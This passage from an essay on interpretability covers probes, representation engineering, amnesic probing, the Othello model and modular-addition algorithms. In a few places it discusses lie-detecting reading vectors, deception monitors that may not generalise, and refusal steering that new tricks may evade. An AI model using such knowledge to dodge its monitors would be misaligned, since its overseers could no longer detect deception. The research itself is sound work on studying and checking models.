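But whether a system can be divided may depend on which parts one chooses. In the XOR network, input a raises the output from 0 to 1 when b is 0 and lowers it from 1 to 0 when b is 1, so a has no fixed effect of its own. Each hidden unit does have a fixed effect, because the output is the weighted sum of the hidden units' activations. Someone who tried to divide the output into separate contributions from a and b would wrongly conclude that the network could not be decomposed. Similarly, the failure of maps based on neurons does not show that maps based on features will fail.

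In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) give another reason to doubt that circuits could ever fully explain a network. They cite a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues of residual networks, which have connections that let information skip layers. Veit and colleagues removed entire layers, and the networks still worked surprisingly well. Later studies found similar robustness in language models. Zou and colleagues consider these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

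That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose the first perceptron network had two copies of unit B, each with a weight of −1 to the output. The network would still compute XOR unless it lost both copies, yet it would be correct to say that it works by using B to cancel A. Such robustness also fits poorly with the claim that networks are non-decomposable. If every layer depended heavily on all the others, we would expect losing one to do a lot of damage.

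### Representations without mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the *Representation Engineering* paper, rejects the search for mechanisms more bluntly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written with Laura Hiscott. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. They consider it only an assumption that a network reasons by specific processes that people could understand.

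Hendrycks and Hiscott support this view with an argument about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation will leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has a short description despite its many parameters, so large size does not always rule out a short description. But the version that researchers built by hand from that description was less robust than the original, which is the kind of loss that Hendrycks and Hiscott predict. However, a structural map does not have to fit into a paragraph. Software engineers describe a large program with many diagrams and consult the one they need.

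Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that more than a decade of research has produced almost no returns. Their best example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Finding the components involved in one task took months, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Some of their other examples don't count specifically against mechanisms. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, the sentences that most activated one neuron showed a clear pattern, but it disappeared with another dataset. This kind of failure to interpret activations can also affect the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. They also cite Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. This shows that a dictionary can make a poor monitor, but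 leaves open whether its features are real parts of the network.

They would study representations instead. Zou and colleagues borrow the idea from a school in neuroscience that explains thought by the activity of whole populations of neurons rather than by connections between individual ones. To find the representation of a concept, they show a language model texts that contain different amounts of the concept, ask it about the amount, and record its activations. For a behaviour such as lying, they compare activations from prompts that call for the behaviour with activations from prompts that do not. They then fit a linear model to the recordings to get a "reading vector", which is a feature direction. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the model, and can also change the model's behaviour by modifying its representations. Increasing honesty in this way raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage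 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Of the views discussed here, this one values representation-based analysis most highly. Such analysis goes beyond observation, because researchers can also intervene by changing a representation. But it leaves out the rest of the process, so someone who can make a model more honest may not know which earlier computations made it dishonest, or how the change affects later layers.

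Research that starts from representations can still study structure. The J-space study also began with a high-level hypothesis from neuroscience, but the researchers then used interventions to find out what the J-space contributes.

### Idealised explanations

Another line of argument accepts that an explanation may be literally false. Critics of LIME object that its linear model computes a different function from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, so that people who rely on it only seem to understand the network. Defenders reply that successful scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law,

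PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where a allows for the attraction and b for the size of the molecules. In a thin gas the corrections are tiny, so someone who knows only the simpler law still understands something about gases. The omission is even informative, since it shows that attraction between molecules makes little difference under those conditions.

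LIME's omissions can be informative in the same way. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished pictures of wolves and huskies was relying on the snow in the background. The explanation assigned no influence to the animal, which was probably not exactly right, but the developers could see from it what was wrong with the classifier.

The defence is convincing for LIME because LIME changes parts of the input to test whether what it leaves out matters. Probes and concept vectors include no such test. In the XOR network, for example, the concept vector for "the output is 1" omits h1, which the network needs. A simplified account of a network's representations can therefore give real understanding without structural transparency, if someone has checked that the omitted parts do not matter for the purpose at hand. LIME's own check is imperfect, since different explanation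 methods often disagree about which factors were important.

Accepting idealisation is compatible with seeking maps of parts. The hand-built curve circuit is an idealised model too, and it describes a process that LIME's linear model does not.

### Knowing what to change

Mechanists can answer most of these views with the practical point that engineers cannot tell from a global property which part to change. In Creel's dumbbell case, for example, measuring the overall shape of the activations would not have helped the researchers decide which neurons to modify. In the experiment on professors and nurses, by contrast, the circuit listed features individually, so a person could choose which ones to switch off.

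The point has exceptions. Gabrielsson and Carlsson used their loop to set the first layer of a new network, and Rabiza reports that Corneanu and colleagues suggest using topological measures to decide when to stop training. But both uses help with building a network rather than repairing a finished one.

Representation engineering is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since it changes the behaviour of finished models without a map of their parts. But correcting a model's representations may leave the source of the fault in place. If nobody knows why a model was dishonest, changing its representations to make it honest is rather like adding a kludge to a climate model. Lenhard and Winsberg warned that programs with many kludges have unknown limitations and are hard to maintain, and an engineer who corrects a network this way takes a similar risk.

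## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Editing a model's honesty, drawing a circuit and running a deception monitor all begin with finding a property in a network's activations. Researchers who do these things disagree about what that finding shows. Someone running a monitor only needs it to work, but someone drawing a circuit also needs evidence that the network uses the property, because an unused property doesn't help explain how the network works.

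A probe can sometimes decode a property from a layer even when the layer doesn't represent that property or the network doesn't use the representation. The probe may have learned the task by itself, which control tasks can reveal, or it may be decoding something that merely correlates with the property. A layer may also carry information that later layers don't use, like unit h3 in the XOR network, or that the network uses for something other than the behaviour in question.

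Which step is harder depends on what "represents" means. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation, whereas philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for something that helps to explain behaviour, so that the system would have failed at its task without it. In the loose sense, decoding a property from a layer easily shows that the layer represents it, but not that the network uses the representation. In the strict sense, decoding alone doesn't even show that the layer represents the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories in between, on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. If such a theory is right, a successful probe is direct evidence of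 representation, but it leaves open whether the network uses the information.

### Properties that the task does not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not require. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For some networks, they selected training data in which a grammatical property never varied. In one set, for example, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help to choose between the three answers. Other networks learned from equally large samples of the ordinary data, in which tense did vary. The researchers then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from both kinds of network.

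The probes did about equally well on both. In one design, they read tense with 82.9 per cent accuracy from the network trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 per cent from the one trained only on the past tense. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Accuracy was 79.5 and 78.8 per cent for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 76.1 and 75.5 per cent for the object. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data.

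Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words at the network's input. The researchers had started with embeddings already trained on other text. When they started with random ones instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent in the same design. A probe can therefore detect information a network started with as well as what it learned for its task. But even with random embeddings, whether tense had varied in training made little difference to accuracy (63.8 against 63.1 per cent).

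In a purer test, using an artificial task, networks had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c, which had no bearing on the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. Probes still detected the c well above chance, although less accurately in smaller networks. Spare capacity apparently helps a network keep information it doesn't need.

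These experiments do not quite show that the networks ignore the properties. Training on past-tense sentences alone never penalises a network for responding to tense, so its answers might change if it were given a sentence in the present tense. Ravichander and colleagues suggest suppressing a property to test whether a network needs it. If performance survives, the network did not need the property, but a drop could come from other damage done by the suppression.

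### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of test on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, then removed the directions it used from BERT's activations. Another probe can often find the same property along other directions, so they repeated the process until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

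Removing directions can hurt performance regardless of what information they carry, so the researchers removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also gave BERT's last stage the correct value of the missing property and retrained that stage to see whether performance recovered. If it did, the loss of the property could explain the drop in performance.

In the first set of experiments, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were right about 94 per cent of the time before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

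| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.00 | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.53 | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
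| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The clearest positive result is for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Removing this information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than 5, and supplying the correct part of speech restored performance completely. The clearest negative result is for the beginnings and ends of phrases. Probes identified them with well over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for always guessing the same label, but word prediction improved very slightly without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone refutes the idea that high probe accuracy implies use.

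The figures for grammatical relations are harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses these relations, but removing them meant removing 738 directions from a layer with 768 dimensions. Random removal on that scale did nearly as much damage, and supplying the correct relation restored accuracy only to 73.78 per cent. In a second set of experiments, which hid the word from BERT, targeted and random removal each reduced accuracy from 56.98 to 4.67 per cent. By the researchers' own rule, when the two reduce accuracy equally, there is no evidence that BERT uses the relations.

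Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing information about where phrases end now lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.19 per cent, compared with 57.27 for random removal. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT may use a property for one task and not for another. Removing broad parts of speech affected some words far more than others, which reveals something about how BERT uses parts of speech that a single accuracy figure would not. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 on determiners (words like "a" and "the"), but only from 43 to 34 on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

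However, the removal covered only information that a linear probe can read, and later layers could sometimes restore what an earlier one had lost. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. The network may therefore use a property even if removing it has little effect on behaviour, because later layers may have recovered it.

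### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity face the same problem. In 2019 the philosophers Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein named the "decoder's dictum", the principle that decoding information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that those patterns represent it. They argued that the dictum is false because a decoder may use information that the brain does not. Ivanova and colleagues cite them for another concern, that artifacts in the data can often explain a decoder's success.

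Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate the two claims that the dictum runs together. A neural response r is sensitive to a feature s if it carries information about it, which they measure as

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces it. The response is functional if it makes the information available to further processing. In their example, a person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it, and researchers look for the brain's representation of ripeness. Activity could spill over from the area that represents ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. A decoder might read ripeness from the neighbour perfectly well. The researchers could also mistake a response to colour for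 a response to ripeness if all the red apples in the experiment were ripe and all the green ones were not. To find out, they would need ripe green apples.

The argument also applies to networks, but network researchers are better able to answer it because they can typically intervene on a network much more precisely than neuroscientists can on a brain.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known case in which researchers found a property with a probe and then showed that the network uses it concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so the colours on the board depend on earlier moves in a complicated way.

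Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on records of Othello games, each a list of squares in the order they were played. They gave the model no information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board, and trained it only to predict the next move. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy, excluding all games with one of the four possible opening moves. This copy made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time.

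They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20 per cent in every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. If these probes had been working out the board from the moves by themselves, they should have done well on the untrained network too. In a model trained on about 110,000 championship games, the lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent.

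To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and changed the activation vector x until the probe reported a black disc there:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the board that the probe reads, B′ is the board with one square altered, and the loss L measures how far p(x) is from B′. Each step moves x a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and α sets the size of the step. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also used earlier activations that still held the old board, which partly undid the change. The researchers therefore edited one layer, let the network compute the next, edited that one, and continued to the last layer.

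Changing the colour of one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, so the edited board can be used to predict what the network should do. Li and colleagues report that the network's predicted moves changed accordingly, and conclude that the representation plays a causal role, though they claim only that it can be used to control the network in certain situations. This result is still much stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because many kinds of damage could make a network play illegal moves, but few would make it play the moves that are legal on the edited board.

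Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues thought that any representation of the board could not have a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later corrected this account. It found that a linear probe succeeds on the same trained network if the labels mark each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

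A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc is then

c = m · t,

where +1 means black. Suppose the activations encode m along one direction and t along another. Then c is XOR in another notation, and no weighted sum of m and t can compute it. A linear probe for colour could still tell whether a square is occupied, but would have to guess the colour. About 47 per cent of the squares in the probe data were occupied, so a probe that guessed the colour of each would be wrong on about 23.5 per cent of squares. The linear probes on the championship network had error rates between 23.6 and 24.3 per cent.

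The successful edits had not revealed this mistake. They showed that the network used information about the board, but the researchers had described that information in terms of black and white, while the network's distinction was closer to "mine" and "yours". Because a part is identified by what it encodes, someone could have confirmed that the network used this information and still labelled its parts wrongly.

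### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding offers a systematic way to assess such cases. She proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property in the sense that philosophers of cognitive science have in mind:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

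Many philosophers accept these conditions in some form. She aims to make them testable and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

Probes test the first. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus what remains once one knows h. A probe's average loss on new examples, measured by cross-entropy, can't be lower on average than that remaining uncertainty. So

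I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss,

and a sufficiently low loss guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. The reverse does not hold, because a poor probe may miss information that is there.

To test whether the network uses information about a property, one has to reduce that information as the rest of the network would read it, while leaving the activation vector otherwise unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. Both requirements are hard to meet, the first because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the property. Harding therefore recommends reducing the information for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests favouring linear and small probes, but stresses that this preference can be overridden. In the Othello network, for example, a strict preference for linear probes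 would have excluded the only ones that worked when squares were labelled black and white.

The third condition matters because representations should help explain mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT classifies the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT's activations can represent a word's part of speech wrongly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a test for this, in which researchers patch in activations that carry a property and check whether the model predictably treats the input as having it.

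| Case | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense in networks trained only on the past tense | yes | not needed for the task, but nobody removed it | not tested |
| Phrase boundaries in BERT, with the word visible | yes | no evidence | not tested |
| Broad parts of speech in BERT | yes | yes, approximately | not tested |
| The board in the Othello network | yes | yes | yes |

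Amnesic probing removes a property without replacing it with a false value, so it doesn't test misrepresentation. The Othello edits test both use and misrepresentation. They change the network's activations to represent one square incorrectly, and the network then predicts moves that are legal on the false board, including some that are illegal on the real one.

Other philosophers doubt that misrepresentation belongs on the list of criteria for diagnosing representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it need not be included, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for deciding when a model has something like beliefs. These may be good reasons to leave misrepresentation out of a definition, but planting a specific error is still a worthwhile experiment,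 because it produces a more specific prediction than removal does.

*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task, which makes claims about representation less general. In BERT, however, phrase boundaries seem to matter slightly when the word is hidden and not at all when it is visible, so a claim that leaves out the task would be wrong in one of the two settings. Even so, task-specific claims cover only the tasks that someone has tested, and structural transparency requires an account of the whole system.

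### Interventions that mislead

Harding's requirement that an intervention leave everything else unchanged is hard to meet, and a failure can be hard to notice. In the XOR network, for example, the output is y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3. Suppose a researcher tests it only on inputs where b is 0. The hidden vector is then (0, 0, 0) when a is 0 and (1, 0, 1) when a is 1, and the output equals a. On these inputs, h1 carries a to the output, h3 carries a but has no effect, and h2 is always 0.

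Suppose the researcher now proposes the feature direction v = (0, −1, 1), which leaves out h1. As a probe, v reads a without error, because −h2 + h3 equals a on both inputs. She then patches along v by running the network with a = 0 and replacing only the part of the hidden vector that lies along v with the corresponding part from the run with a = 1. This changes (0, 0, 0) to (0, −½, ½), and the output becomes 0 − 2·(−½) = 1, the same as when a = 1. The reverse patch, from the run with a = 0 into the run with a = 1, changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, ½, ½), and the output becomes 0. Both the probe and the intervention suggest that v is how the network represents a, but the unit that carries a to the output is h1.

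The effect comes from combining two units that have no effect separately. Patching h3 alone changes nothing because its output weight is 0, and patching h2 alone changes nothing because h2 is 0 in both runs. But patching along v gives h2 a new value that depends on h3, and h2 does affect the output. In one direction that value is −½, which a ReLU unit can never output.

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023. They showed that patching along a direction that includes a causally disconnected part can activate a normally dormant pathway, making the model behave as if a feature had changed. They gave a mathematical example and found cases in language models, in tasks such as recalling facts. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem intuitively right, so a test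 based on it could reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and his co-authors had trained and evaluated their interventions.

The reply has a point about definitions. If a network encodes a feature across many units, we shouldn't reject a feature direction just because it includes some units that do nothing, as a good one may well do. But the dispute does not affect the XOR example, since anyone can see from the weights that v misidentifies the route from a to the output. It is probably safest to check whether each part of a proposed direction varies with the feature in normal runs and affects the output, and whether the patch puts units into states they would otherwise never reach. Similar checks are worth making for the Othello edits, which also changed activations by following a probe's gradient.

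### Causal evidence and new inputs

The illusion disappears when the researcher tests inputs where b is 1. If she patches along v from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the output doesn't change, although it should go from 1 to 0. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many interpretability findings fail in the same way. A probe works on its test set but fails on other data, or an edit to a model's knowledge disappears when someone paraphrases the question. In their view, the original evidence fit several explanations, and the researchers had not done enough to tell them apart.

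Some researchers sort claims about neural networks by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe that predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request establishes an association, so researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If they patch the layer and the model refuses more often, they have shown the effect of an intervention on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the intervention will work against new tricks for getting round refusals. A counterfactual claim concerns one particular case, such as what change in activation would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered.

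The distinction between sufficient and necessary causes matters especially for a map of a network's parts. If changing some components changes a behaviour, they are sufficient to shift it, but they may not be necessary. Other components might also shift it, and the model might produce the behaviour without the ones researchers found. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat "this circuit influences the behaviour" and "this is the circuit for the behaviour" as separate claims that need separate evidence.

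A pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on the study's interpretation of common verbs. It counted "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode something. The study attributes the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

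Their view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision also seems too pessimistic in one respect. Because a network's runs are reproducible, researchers can repeat the exact case with a different activation and see what would have happened. But they can't easily check whether their change altered only one concept. That difficulty affects ordinary interventions too, as the example of v shows.

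Researchers who judge methods only by their practical results may reply that a probe or steering vector needs no causal account if it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. It is fair to ask this of anyone who expects a deception monitor to work in new situations, even if they have no interest in the network's structure.

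### What the edited board leaves unexplained

A probe combined with a well-controlled intervention can establish much more than decoding alone: that a layer contains a property in a form the rest of the network uses, and that changing the property changes the output in a specific way. Under the four-part test, this identifies a part and one relation, the part's contribution to the output. Mechanists can fairly claim this much for the Othello board. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that even when a property has a proven causal role, the mechanisms that process it remain uncertain. For example, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm performance even if the network did not process that information until several layers later.

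A network could compute the legal moves from an Othello board in at least two ways. It could start at each empty square and search outwards for a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. It could also start at each of the player's discs and follow lines of the opponent's discs until it reaches an empty square. Both procedures give the same legal moves on every board, including edited ones, so the edits cannot show which one the network uses. That would require studying what the later layers compute from the board, and in what order.

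How the network arrives at the board is equally unclear. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts models trained on Othello games as further support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a system instead of memorising patterns. It describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. If f(B) is the network's representation of a board B, this suggests that each move should change the representation in step with the board:

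f(board after the move) = g(f(board before the move), move),

for some update rule g. A probe can show that the right representation is present after every move, but not that the network computes each one from the last. In fact, it cannot do so one move per layer throughout a game. Each layer reads only what the layer below has computed for the current and earlier moves, and there are eight layers, while a game can last 60 moves. The network must therefore work out most boards by some shortcut, and the evidence for that comes from the architecture, not from the probes or the edits.

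## Whether the arrangement of representations fixes the computation

Both ways of finding legal moves in Othello could start from the same representation of the board, so knowing how a network arranges its features may not be enough to know how it processes them. Researchers can better judge how much the arrangement narrows the possibilities on a task simple enough for them to work out the whole algorithm. The most studied such task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

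### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine ordinary layers of units with attention. In attention, the vector at one position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, with weights computed from the input. Attention can therefore multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

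They concluded that it treats numbers as angles. The algorithm relies on the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and on a similar one for sines:

1. The network turns a and b into points on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
2. It multiplies and combines these coordinates to get the point for the sum: cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
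3. It gives every candidate answer c a score, or logit: cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.
4. It adds up the scores from five circles with different frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but on a single circle the two numbers next to the right answer score 0.998. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so the right answer stands out more clearly when the network adds the scores from five circles.

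Nanda and colleagues got their first clue to the computation from the arrangement of the representations. They split the learned vectors for the 113 numbers into waves and found that nearly all their content lay at six frequencies, five of which mattered in later layers. They then examined the weights and found that the map from the last hidden layer to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, a single function, cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than guessing.

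This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that it doesn't explain how the ReLU layer computes the values that the algorithm needs. Nanda and colleagues found good formulas for what most of the 512 units in that layer output, but they didn't show how the layer produces those outputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still lists the question of how a trained network uses its circles to do the addition.

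### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can represent numbers as points on the same circles and still add them in different ways. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight, so it can only add the vectors for the two numbers, not multiply them. Both networks learned the task perfectly and represented the numbers on circles.

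Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm from the earlier paper the clock, and attributed it to the network with normal attention. They attributed a new algorithm, the pizza, to the other network. The pizza algorithm works with the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor is a point at half the angle of the sum. The first factor moves the midpoint closer to the centre, and when it is negative, puts it on the opposite side. On a clock face where each hour is 30 degrees and 0 is at 0 degrees, some midpoints are:

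| Pair | Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

All the midpoints for pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, at an angle of either 15 or 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. A network can double the angle with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, since 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite.

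The pizza algorithm gives the logit |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the algorithms apart:

| Test | Constant attention ("pizza") | Normal attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a's vector and b's vector | 99.37% | 33.36% |
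| Share of the variation in the right answer's logit that remains among pairs with the same a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first result follows largely from the design, since a network that can only add two vectors will respond in nearly the same way to a small change in either one. It rules out the clock algorithm but doesn't establish that the network uses the pizza algorithm. The second result is more informative, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as decisive. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy also fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

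They also compared the formulas directly with the logits of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance, but the clock formula, which they consider wrong for this network, still explained about 75 per cent. A researcher who had thought only of the clock could easily have mistaken this for a good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial data, where each formula explains 0.81 of the variance of the other. The pizza formula's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, has an average of 2/π and an average square of ½, so the best multiple of the clock formula explains (2/π)²/½ = 8/π², or 0.81, of the pizza's variance.

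Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. As they increased it, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular representations.

### A dispute over shape

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the contrast between clock and pizza networks. They studied the inputs to the ReLU units in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the units by frequency and looked at how each group as a whole arranged the pairs of numbers. Both networks arranged the pairs as a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make, whereas a clock should by this stage have placed each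 pair on a circle at the angle of its sum.

Their explanation starts from a formula that fits most units in the first ReLU layer. Before the ReLU, such a unit computes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the unit has learned for the two numbers. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit of a group, the group's activations depend only on the midpoint, which gives a disc. If the two shifts are independent, the group keeps a and b separate, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved this and then trained 703 networks of each of four designs to see which shifts occur. Networks with constant and normal attention had very similar distributions, about 0.03 apart on a measure where identical distributions score 0. Both were at least 0.17 from a design that feeds the two vectors to the ReLU layer side by side instead of adding them. That design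 learned a torus.

They conclude that clocks are possible in theory but do not occur naturally, and that all four designs use one algorithm, since a disc is a flattened torus. Their best argument against the earlier tests is that the side-by-side design scores like a clock on both nudging and distance, even though it has no attention with which to multiply. The tests apparently detect whether units use different shifts for a and b, not whether attention multiplies anything.

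The evidence for a single algorithm is weaker. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the nudging test on their own networks, constant and normal attention gave clearly different results. They rate the difference "very strong" in a table, but in the accompanying text they describe the two designs as very close on every test. They also found that a few units in networks with normal attention carry the product term that a clock needs. Moreover, they infer one algorithm from one family of shapes, which is the inference in question. Finding a disc of midpoints doesn't establish how later layers deal with pairs near the centre, where the two published networks behaved differently.

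Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a paper by some of the same researchers, compares the networks to one program compiled into different machine code. It argues that they all split the problem into a few smaller ones and combine the answers, but it allows that "very different pizza or clock circuits" may compute the features. In Creel's terms, knowing the shared strategy is functional transparency, while knowing the circuits is structural transparency. Zhong and colleagues probably distinguished their two algorithms too sharply, but networks that share a strategy can still differ in how they carry it out.

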